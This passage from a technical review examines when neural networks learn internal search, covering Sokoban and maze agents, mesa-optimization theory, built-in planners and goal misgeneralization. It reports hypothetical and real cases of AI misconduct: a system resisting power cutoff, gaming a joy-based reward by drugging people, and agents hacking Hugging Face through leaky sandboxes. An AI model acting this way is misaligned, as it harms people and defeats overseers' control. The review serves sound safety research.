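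The ARC scores are weak evidence about planning. HRM learns during training which transformation each puzzle's identifying code stands for. At test time, it receives the code but not the puzzle's examples. TRM also uses such codes, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM's accuracy fell to zero when the code was blank or random. Voting over 1,000 answers to altered copies of each puzzle accounted for 10.75 points of TRM's score.

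#### Reasoning or guessing

Sudoku and mazes are better tasks for studying search. Wang and colleagues drew HRM's answer after each step. In mazes, HRM seemed to explore several routes at once and then drop the blocked or inefficient ones. In Sudoku, it filled in digits, ran into conflicts and changed them, which the researchers compared to depth-first search. They did not claim to know what algorithm the network uses.

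Depth-first search records its choices so it can return to the most recent one with an untried alternative. A series of draft answers can't show whether the network keeps such a record or just overwrites conflicting digits.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with only one empty square, which a method that checked the rules would fill at once. They attribute this to the missing fixed point, which lets the network move away from a correct state. On harder puzzles, the answer became correct in one sudden step rather than improving steadily. The network also had several fixed points, so it could settle on a wrong answer.

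Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be "guessing". They propose getting more or better guesses from it, for example by altering the input slightly and running it again.

The sudden step is consistent with search, since a depth-first search also has no solution until it finds one. But it counts against the idea that the network refines its answer gradually. The failure with one empty square is harder to reconcile with search, although a network could search on hard puzzles and still mishandle easy ones that differ from its training data.

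Settling the question would require changing the network's internal states and measuring the effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) attempts this with interventions across puzzles and steps, and a comparison with four transformers, some of which have a recurrent module. It also cautions that reading information out of a network shows what its features can represent, but not how the network uses them.

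### Loops in language models

Graves also tested ACT on text, training it to predict Wikipedia one character at a time. The extra computation did not improve its predictions much, but the network performed more updates where the next character was hard to predict, such as at the spaces between words and the ends of sentences.

The Universal Transformer of 2018 repeats a transformer block and uses a version of ACT to decide when to stop. Banino and colleagues replaced its stopping mechanism with PonderNet's and tested both versions on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks on short texts. Both solved all 20 tasks. The original had an average error of 0.29% and took 10,161 steps, while the PonderNet version had an average error of 0.15% and took 1,658. The number of loops a network uses therefore depends on how it learned to stop, and can be several times the number needed.

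In 2025, Geiping and colleagues applied recurrent depth to a larger language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Knutson and colleagues group the model with networks that use more computation at test time to get better results. Such a model revises lists of numbers between words, whereas most reasoning models write out their steps as text.

Better answers after more loops could come from search, gradual refinement or looking up one fact after another. These are easier to tell apart in mazes than in ordinary text, because a researcher can enlarge a maze and leave everything else the same, or check the output against dead-end filling on thousands of examples. Few questions in ordinary language have a known algorithm to compare against. To show search in a looped language model, researchers would need evidence like that from the DRC: several candidate continuations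 present at the same time, a mechanism that selects one, and edits that change which one is selected.

### More steps, larger problems and search

A network can improve with extra steps without being able to solve larger problems or carrying out a search internally. These are three separate results, and any one can occur without the others.

| Network and task | Do more steps help? | Does it solve larger problems than in training? | Do the steps carry out a search? |
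|---|---|---|---|
| Deep thinking network, prefix sums | Yes | Yes, from 32 bits to 512 | No search needed |
| Deep thinking network, mazes | Yes | Yes, from 9×9 to 201×201, on mazes without loops | Output mostly matches dead-end filling |
| HRM, Sudoku | Yes | Training and test puzzles were the same size | Unclear |
| DRC, Sokoban | Yes, for the first several pauses | Only to a limited extent | Good evidence that it generates and selects routes |

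Prefix sums are the clearest case of extrapolation without search. Each output bit is determined by the previous output bit and the current input bit, so the network has no alternatives to compare and only has to apply one rule correctly many times. This is not planning, but accuracy changes with the number of iterations in much the same way as it does for mazes.

By contrast, the DRC's routes compete inside the network, but it failed on large zigzag corridors no matter how long it paused, so a search that works well at one scale can fail at another.

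Dead-end filling is harder to classify. The FAR AI researcher calls the maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too narrow to make it useful for studying more capable optimizers. The network probably doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because it removes cells that cannot be on the route and never scores possible routes against each other.

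*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* uses "search" only for a process that explicitly considers possible future steps before choosing the next one, and notes that this can be hard to distinguish from a collection of good heuristics. Mazes with loops make the distinction easier to test, because finding the shortest route means choosing between routes that all reach the goal. DT-Net leaves the loops in its answer. Knutson and colleagues' own network, IT-Net, handled loops better than DT-Net even when neither had trained on mazes with loops. It produced single routes, but not reliably the shortest. Its route was as short as possible in one maze, but in another it took 11 steps where 8 would have been enough.

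## When gradient descent finds search by itself: theory and controlled evidence

The DRC learned to generate routes and choose between them in Sokoban, while DT-Net learned to solve mazes without comparing routes. Researchers have proposed several conditions that could explain when training produces search. The network needs enough computation to run a search, and searching should be a more compact solution than storing the answers. Gradient descent also has to be able to reach that solution from random weights, and the task has to reward searching.

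### How far information can travel

DRC(3,3) makes nine module updates per move. If each update uses a 3×3 kernel, a square can influence squares up to nine cells away, straight or diagonally, before the agent acts. That is just enough to cross a 10×10 Sokoban board.

However, a route has to follow the open squares. Inside the outer wall, four full rows joined at alternating ends form a winding passage of 35 squares. A procedure that spreads along the passage one square per update needs 34 updates to cross it, so it cannot finish within three moves. This limit applies only to procedures that work square by square. Nine layers let every square receive information about the whole board, and a very wide network could in principle store the right response to each layout.

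The DRC's design also relaxes the limit. A shortcut gives every square a summary of the board, so some information crosses the board at once, and the memory lets the network keep extending a partial route on the next move. Without such memory, Anokhin and colleagues' one-layer network solved almost no levels.

The network depth a planning problem requires depends on the problem's structure. Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, divide planning problems into three classes by how the required width and depth grow with the number of objects and the length of the plan. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result about computation time. For an input of length n, a policy can solve some decision problems optimally in about n³ steps, while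 every policy limited to n² steps does arbitrarily worse on them. There are also problems on which the limited policy is perfect in training but fails on infinitely many longer tasks. The proofs use specially constructed problems, so they do not show whether these results apply to Sokoban.

Ghugare and colleagues repeated a small gated block up to ten times without adding weights. Going from one repetition to ten raised success as much as tenfold on hard box-moving and robot manipulation tasks, but only slightly on navigation. On a 4×5 version of the puzzle Lights Out, ten repetitions gave a success rate of 72.3%, compared with 0.3% for a deep network without repetition that had about five times as many weights.

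An agent with more computation might do better only because it explores better and so collects better training data. To check this, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second, passive agent on data the first one collected. A passive agent with five repetitions did well even when the agent collecting the data used one repetition and played badly. The data already contained most of what the passive agent needed, and the extra computation let it learn from that data.

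None of this shows that the repeated block is performing a search. In Lights Out, each press flips the neighbouring switches, the order of presses does not matter, and pressing a switch twice cancels out. A player can therefore solve the puzzle as a set of linear equations, which takes many steps of calculation but does not require comparing possible futures.

### Simple rules with complicated solutions

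Search should have an advantage when the rules of a problem are simple but its best moves follow no simple pattern. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed such a problem in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step doubles the number and drops any whole part, which shifts the digits one place to the left. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the first digit after the point is 1.

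The agent has two actions. Action 0 only shifts the digits left. Action 1 also adds 2⁻ᴴ, which normally flips digit H of the new number, and carries a small penalty. The planning horizon H equals 1/(1 − γ). Suppose H is 4 and the state is 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110, and action 1 leads to 0.0111. The added 1 reaches the front three steps later and earns a reward larger than the penalty.

The best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0. Plotted against the state, this policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and over two million for H = 20, but the rules have at most three straight pieces per action. A standard network with one hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 pieces, and Dong and colleagues proved that any network of fixed depth needs exponentially many units to earn 92% of the best possible reward. If the agent plans k steps ahead with the true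 rules, its value function needs only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces, so each step of planning halves the number.

Such problems also occur by chance. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems whose rules had at most four pieces, and 8.6% of them had best policies with more than 100 pieces. On one generated problem, DQN failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units. Adding a programmed planner that looked three steps ahead with a learned model brought the reward close to the maximum. Dong and colleagues attribute DQN's failure to the network's limited ability to represent the values. The network has too few pieces for the exact values, which have roughly 40,000, but enough for the best policy, which has only 765, so difficulty in training could explain part of the failure.

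The constructed problem also has a compact solution without search. An agent can double the number H times, drop the whole-number part each time, and check whether the result is below one half. A deep network could do this without considering two actions. The proof therefore shows the advantage of repeated computation, of which search is only one kind.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap using circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. In their simplest example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two chosen bits, and the reward is for reaching all zeros. A small circuit of fixed depth can represent these rules. But the agent can reach the goal only if the number of ones is even, and a fixed-depth circuit that checks this must grow faster than any polynomial in n. The optimal value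 function therefore needs a much larger circuit than the rules. They extended the result to a broad class of problems. In five simulated control tasks, they also found that small networks approximated the rules and rewards more accurately than the values.

A problem can have a complicated value function but a simple policy. In the bit-flipping problem, the agent only has to flip any two ones at every step, without working out whether the number of ones is even. A network trained to choose actions could learn that rule without computing the values. Dong and colleagues' problem is better evidence because its policy is also complicated for a shallow network. However, when they tried several realistic control tasks, they found that a large enough network could represent the values in all of them.

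### Parts that match the steps of an algorithm

A network may be able to represent an algorithm and still need too many examples to learn it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, proposed that a network learns from fewer examples if its parts match the steps of the algorithm. They call this *algorithmic alignment*. Suppose a network has n modules, and it would carry out the algorithm if module i computed the function fᵢ. Let C(fᵢ) be the number of examples that module i needs to learn fᵢ to a given accuracy with a given probability. The network then aligns with the algorithm at level M if:

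n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ) ≤ M

A smaller M means better alignment. The definition favours networks with few modules, each of which has an easy step to learn.

Keyulu Xu and colleagues tested the idea on several kinds of network, all of which fitted their training data perfectly. One task was to find the shortest path between objects when the network also had to learn the distances. A graph network updates every object from all the others, as the Bellman–Ford algorithm does. It reached 94% accuracy on new problems with four rounds of updates and 95% with seven, but generalised poorly with fewer rounds. Doubling the training data from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round network's accuracy by 23 points, but raised the accuracy of Deep Sets, which processes each object separately before adding up the results, by only 0.2 points.

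Graph networks failed at the harder task of deciding whether any subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero. A network that tried every subset solved 98% of the problems, but its designers had built in the exhaustive search.

The definition explains why a VIN learned more from limited data when its sweeps shared weights. Suppose the layers that read the map need 500 examples and a sweep needs 100. If the sweeps that share weights count as one module, the network has two modules and M is 2 × 500 = 1,000. With 20 separate sweeps, it has 21 modules and M is 21 × 500 = 10,500.

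GPPN is a problem for the theory. Its LSTM has to learn the whole update, including anything equivalent to the maximum over actions, so it should align less well with value iteration and need more data than VIN. Yet VIN did not beat it in any of Lee and colleagues' comparisons. VIN's inability to represent walls cannot be the whole explanation, because Hyper-VIN had no such limit and did worse than VIN. Both networks were hard to train, whereas the definition of alignment assumes that each module can learn its step.

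The supporting theorem makes a similar assumption. Xu and colleagues proved that M examples are enough when each module trains in turn on the correct intermediate results. A network that learns to search by itself never receives those results. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) also restricts the guarantee to the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which networks are so wide that their weights hardly change in training.

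Alignment may be more useful for predicting which kind of search a network will learn than whether it will search at all. The DRC's convolutions are better suited to spreading a plan across a map than to searching a game tree, and the DRC learned to plan in the first way.

### Solutions that training cannot reach

Gradient descent may fail to find a search procedure even when the procedure is compact and well matched to the network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training improves a network in small steps, so it needs a path from random weights to the search procedure along which the score rises more or less steadily. A search procedure may need most of its parts in place before it helps at all.

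*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested this with *star graphs*, in which several chains of equal length lead out from a central node. The network receives the list of connections and the node at the end of one chain, and must name the first node on that chain. Nothing near the centre shows which chain is right. Each network trained on chains of a single length and learned only from the final answer, so tracing half of a chain was no better than guessing.

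A transformer with eight layers learned to solve chains of three nodes but failed at four. More layers, wider layers or more attention heads did not help. After further training on the task, much larger language models reached a length of five. Models trained on chains of five could solve chains of up to eight, although training directly on chains of six, seven or eight never raised performance above chance. The models evidently had enough computation for the longer chains but could not learn the method by training on them.

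Adding easier training examples seems to let gradient descent find search. Yi Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. The two studies also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of easier examples. Guez and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the DRC's poor results when trained on only 1,000 levels.

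Star graphs test whether a network can discover a long calculation, but they hardly test search. Attention patterns in the successful small transformers suggest that the models traced the chain backward from its end. Each node on the way back has only one predecessor, so there are no alternatives to compare.

### Tasks that reward search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training will favour search when the tasks are varied. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, and there are N situations that each need a completely different policy. If a learned search contributes x bits in each situation and costs f(x) bits to learn, training can spend the remaining bits on ready-made responses, divided among all N situations. The best amount of search is the x that maximises:

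(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 20 situations, the best x is 10, which gives 505 bits per situation, only slightly more than the 500 from ready-made responses alone. With 200 situations, the best x is 100, which gives 100 bits per situation, double the 50 without search. Search therefore helps more when there are more situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it makes a strong assumption about different policies. In Sokoban, the rule against pushing a box into an empty corner applies on every level, so a network can reuse ready-made responses instead of learning new ones for each level. When Guez and colleagues varied the number of training levels, they measured only how many levels the DRC solved. No published study appears to have checked whether networks trained on few levels contain fewer or weaker plans.

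The second argument, from compression, is that a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn in a long maze, so a preference for simple solutions could produce a maze solver even from a single training maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect this preference to come from weight sharing, limited network size, explicit penalties on the weights and networks' general tendency to fit simple functions. They also expect memory to make search more likely, by giving the network longer to compute, and a penalty on running time to make it less likely.

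However, search is not always the simplest general solution. DT-Net's training mazes could be solved by dead-end filling, which is simpler, and the network learned something close to that. Compression can produce search only if the task has no simpler general solution.

### When thinking is worth the delay

A DRC performs its nine updates before every move without losing any reward, but an agent that stops to think has to give up time. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, studied when reward alone teaches an agent to stop and think. In their *thought MDP*, a thought action changes only the agent's internal thought state and gives no reward.

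With non-negative rewards and a discount on delay, an optimal policy never thinks, because it could take the same actions immediately and get the reward sooner. Thinking can still emerge during learning, when the agent's policy is better in one thought state than in another. Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.3 from acting in its current thought state and 0.8 from acting after one thought. With a discount factor of 0.9, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so policy improvement selects it. If the return after thinking were only 0.33, discounting would reduce it to 0.297, and policy improvement would select acting immediately.

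The initial policy therefore matters. In a 5×5 grid, Hanna and Corrado first trained a transformer by imitation to go to one corner when given the signal A and to the opposite corner when given B. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order, and allowed it to output A or B as thoughts. This agent learned much faster than a pre-trained agent that could not output the signals. Agents without pre-training never learned the task, with or without thoughts. The pre-trained agent with thoughts output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. It had learned to trigger skills it already had, and it did not look ahead.

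Ghugare and colleagues dispute the emphasis on pre-training, since their agents started from random weights and still benefited from more computation. The two results are compatible because Ghugare and colleagues fixed the number of repetitions in advance and did not penalize them, whereas Hanna and Corrado's agent had to learn to choose an action that carried a penalty.

The DRC, which walks in loops while it plans, lies between these cases. The loops reduce its reward, but the agent had no pre-training, so the useful difference between thinking and not thinking must have developed as it learned to extend routes. On medium levels, it also gained less from pauses as training continued, which fits the idea that thinking is most useful while the policy is still poor. But the theorem does not strictly apply, because Sokoban has negative rewards and a DRC may be unable to compute the best move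 immediately.

### Planning or knowing where you are

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a setting closer to animal life. In their simulated environment, ForageWorld, an agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators on a 96×96 map, but it sees only 9×11 squares at a time. A recurrent network survived much better than a network without memory. It explored each new map first and later returned to useful places, preferring those where it had met fewer predators.

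A linear formula could estimate the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future from the network's state. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as evidence of long-range memory and planning. But they had also trained the network to report its current position, and without this training the estimates were no better than chance. An agent's current position also helps to predict its later positions, whether or not it has a plan. The researchers did not edit the network's state to test whether the agent would go somewhere else. The comparison with the memoryless network shows that memory helps when the agent cannot see the whole map at once, but memory would help there even without planning.

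### The conditions and their tests

The table lists each condition with the experiment that comes closest to testing it. An asterisk marks a condition that no experiment has varied on its own. Even for the conditions without an asterisk, the experiments measured how well the agents performed or learned, not whether changing the condition made a search appear inside the network.

| Condition | Experiment that varied it | Outcome | Confound |
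|---|---|---|---|
| Enough computation per decision | Ghugare and colleagues repeated one block up to ten times | Large gains on several hard tasks | Extra steps may serve a calculation without search |
| Memory between moves | Anokhin and colleagues reset the state before each move | Much lower success, especially with one layer | Memory also adds computation over time |
| Simple rules, complicated policy* | Dong and colleagues added a planner to DQN | Near-optimal reward on a generated problem | People programmed the planner |
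| Parts that match the algorithm* | Keyulu Xu and colleagues compared architectures; Lee and colleagues compared VIN with GPPN | Matching parts helped on paths between objects, but not in VIN | Some matching networks are hard to train |
| A path of gradual improvement* | Yi Xu and colleagues trained on one chain length at a time; Saparov and colleagues mixed difficulties | Three steps in a small transformer, against at least 15 | Separate studies with different set-ups |
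| Varied tasks | Guez and colleagues changed the number of Sokoban levels | More levels improved generalisation | Fewer levels may also remove easy early practice |
| Pressure towards simple solutions* | None | Unknown | A simple rule may beat search |
| No penalty on computing time* | Pascanu and colleagues charged an agent for imagined steps | It imagined less as the price rose | The agent had a built-in planner |
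| An initial policy that thinking can improve | Hanna and Corrado compared agents with and without pre-training | Only pre-trained agents learned the task | The thoughts triggered known skills, with no lookahead |

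## Whether building search in prevents unwanted learned search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that programmers who don't want a network to develop its own search could supply one themselves, an approach they called *hard-coded optimization*. The search is ordinary code, and the network learns only the objective for the search to maximise. They reasoned that the more optimisation this code does, the less the network needs to do internally. Their example was MCTS, which the best Go and chess programs already used.

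Readers questioned this idea in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the post version of this part of the paper. One asked how building search in would help, since the danger comes from a wrong objective and the network would still be learning the objective. The reply was that it might prevent mesa-optimisation altogether, not that it would make the objective more correct. Another commenter expected programmers to gain more control because they could train a separate objective directly towards the goal they want, whereas in a large LSTM that had learned its own search, nobody would know which weights represent the objective. The same commenter warned that the objective could still be very wrong in unfamiliar situations.

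Hubinger and colleagues later describe one way to gain this control, which is to train a model to predict the real reward and use it in a strong programmed search. VIN shows why this direct training matters, because it learned penalties for walls that were not in the real reward. Training on real rewards corrects such errors even when they improve the agent's play, but only if they show up in training.

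### Why a network might look ahead anyway

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model of varied tasks helps show when the prevention argument works. In the example with 200 situations, ready-made responses alone supplied 50 bits per situation, and learned search raised this to 100. Suppose a programmed search adds 50 bits in every situation. If 100 bits are enough for perfect performance, the programmed search and the ready-made responses together reach that level, and learned search adds nothing. If more is always better, the best amount of learned search stays the same, because adding 50 bits to every option doesn't change which option is best. The argument therefore works only if training stops rewarding improvement beyond some level of performance. An agent that plays against itself rarely reaches such a level, since its opponent improves too.

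The training targets can also encourage networks to look ahead internally, however good the programmed search is. AlphaZero and MuZero train their policy networks to predict the results of that search, and a network that looks ahead may predict them better. Looking ahead may similarly help the value network, which has to evaluate positions at the edge of the search tree, before the game is over.

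Leela's policy network, which trains this way, looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports 92% accuracy in reading the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations, in positions where the network had found a single best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position. Programming a search did not stop the network from computing something about the future, though it may have reduced what the network learned to do internally.

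Building a planner into a network doesn't guarantee that the planner and the rest of the network do separate work either. For example, XLVIN's encoder held much of the information about state values before the planning steps ran. VIN has less capacity for this because a small convolutional network produces its reward map. The argument that built-in search prevents unwanted learned search is most plausible for designs like VIN, where the learned part is small and isn't trained to imitate a search.

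### Finding and changing the objective

A researcher can display and edit a VIN's reward map, which shows where the network is heading in one maze, but not why. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door was red. A VIN trained on those mazes would put its peak on the door whether it had learned to value doors or red things. If it had learned to value red things, a researcher could see the mistake on the map of a new maze with a blue door and a red object, before the agent moved. This is an advantage over a DRC, in which nobody has isolated an objective, but it depends on someone thinking to test a blue door.

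MuZero is harder to interpret. Its predicted rewards and values describe hidden states with no fixed meaning, so Guei and colleagues needed a decoder. Each predicted value also combines the agent's goal with a forecast of how well the agent will do, so a surprisingly high value could come from a wrong goal or a wrong forecast.

*One Life to Learn* (2025) presents a system whose model and goal are both readable. The system learns a symbolic model of its environment from unguided exploration, and the researchers wrote reward functions in code for three scenarios. They then used the model to compare two plans in each scenario. In one about fighting zombies, for example, one plan was to fight immediately. The model ranked the better plan higher all three times. However, people also wrote the plans, so the test doesn't show that a search using the model would find good ones.

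Changing the objective helps only if the rest of the system can work toward the new one. MuZero's model may omit anything that did not affect rewards in its old task. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested learned models on tasks with new goals, using states and actions that were individually familiar but rarely combined in expert demonstrations. A model trained on Push-T, an object-pushing task, did poorly on Avoid-T, which required only familiar movement in two dimensions. Several families of models failed in similar ways, even though the agents were given the right goal, because the models were not good enough for the agents to reach it.

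General networks may be less opaque than the contrast with planners suggests. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof also provides a way to extract this model from the agent's policy. But the method only works if the agent's goal is already known, so it cannot reveal an unknown objective, and built-in planners are still more transparent in that respect.

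*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that perfect insight into an AI system's world model would be enough for robust alignment, and is a more realistic aim than also understanding the system's goals and heuristics. If researchers could read MuZero's hidden states, they could at least see which situations the search was steering towards.

Others hope to control the search directly. In an online discussion of such designs, one participant argued that a limit on the depth of a tree search is easier to understand than a limit on a neural network's computation. Someone replied that nobody knows how deep a search must go to find a dangerous plan, which may be shorter than the intended one.

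### A capable planner with the wrong goal

An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal even if it contains no learned optimiser. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* and point out that it can happen without mesa-optimisation.

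These agents were model-free, but each had a learned value function, which many planners use to compare possible futures. Langosco and colleagues tested this function by comparing its output on 950 images, with and without a coin. Its values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A search guided by these values would probably also head for the end of the level, and improving the search would only make it get there more reliably.

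The policy had learned yet another goal. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there, although the value function gave its highest scores just before the wall. MuZero also learns a policy and a value function, and its search combines them. If the two have learned different wrong goals, the agent's behaviour could depend on how long it searches, since more simulations reduce the policy's influence.

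A predictor trained directly on rewards would face the same ambiguity, because touching the coin and reaching the end wall predict the reward equally well in the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of those levels, however, greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved.

Nobody appears to have published results of the coin test for an agent that searches over a learned model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the closest work. It studies agents that set their own targets and plan how to reach them, and adds an estimator that learns to reject targets the agent cannot reach. It suggests that this also reduces goal misgeneralisation, but it was not designed to test that idea. Such an estimator would not reject the end wall in CoinRun, because the agent can reach it.

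### Planning with guardrails

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who founded the company AMI Labs, proposes explicit planning as a route to both capability and safety. LeCun (2024) wanted AI systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In the architecture that LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, presents, a learned model M predicts the result of each action in an abstract representation. A search then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

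total cost = C(s_T) + Σ G(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

C measures how far the final state is from completing the task, and G is a *guardrail* cost for unsafe states along the way. Suppose a kitchen robot can carry a knife past a child, with a task cost of 10, or take a longer route around the table, with a cost of 14. If the guardrail adds 20 for passing close to a child, the totals are 30 and 14, so the robot takes the longer route. The guardrail applies to every plan, including plans the robot has never tried, so the robot doesn't need to learn a separate habit for each situation.

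Now suppose the guardrail is a learned network that misclassifies a crouching child as furniture and adds nothing. The totals become 10 and 14, and the robot walks past the child. The search makes such errors more dangerous because it compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest total, which favors plans whose danger the guardrail underestimates over equally good plans whose danger it estimates correctly.

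*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) raised this objection to an earlier version of the design, in which people hard-wire a cost module that training cannot change, and a separate learned critic estimates future costs. Byrnes argued that nobody knows what to put in the module to make an AI system care about people. LeCun had suggested rewarding signs of joy in nearby humans. One way to do this would be to train a network on labelled video and then freeze it, but the system could get high scores from that network by keeping people on drugs, or by making films that happen to score well. Freezing the cost module protects it from later changes but also preserves any mistakes in it. The critic creates a second problem because it has to judge plans unlike anything in its experience.

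Byrnes also objected to some of the proposed drives. A system that wants to avoid hunger, measured by its battery level, has a reason to stop people from cutting off its electricity. Removing that drive would not be enough, since many other goals are easier to achieve with more power and resources.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* defends a modified version of LeCun's design. It concedes that the design is not provably safe, but says that other practical approaches, including training on human feedback, are not either. That is a fair reply to a demand for proof, but it gives no reason to expect a programmed planner to be safer than the alternatives.

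One participant in the debate considered a planning agent hidden inside the world model an unlikely failure that developers could guard against. Preventing learned search would not reduce the danger this participant considered more obvious, which was that every part would do its intended job and the system would still find and carry out a harmful plan.

LeCun blames recent incidents on poor engineering. He says the agents that hacked Hugging Face did what people had asked of them and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Better containment would help with any architecture, so his diagnosis is not evidence for built-in planning in particular.

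### The price in capability

LeCun does not expect safety to reduce capability. He writes in his slides that systems that map states directly to actions have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". The DRC is a counterexample, because it learned to plan routes without a built-in planner. It also outscored the built-in planners on Sokoban, and GPPN outscored VIN on small mazes, so developers who insisted on a built-in planner would sometimes have ended up with a weaker system.

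How much performance is lost by discouraging learned search depends on the design. On long maze routes, Highway VIN was far better than GPPN, and Leela plays much better with its search than without it. But Leela's search relies on a network that itself looks ahead, and removing the incentive for the network to look ahead would greatly reduce performance. MuZero's raw network became much weaker when Hamrick and colleagues replaced its search-based policy targets with one-step lookahead.
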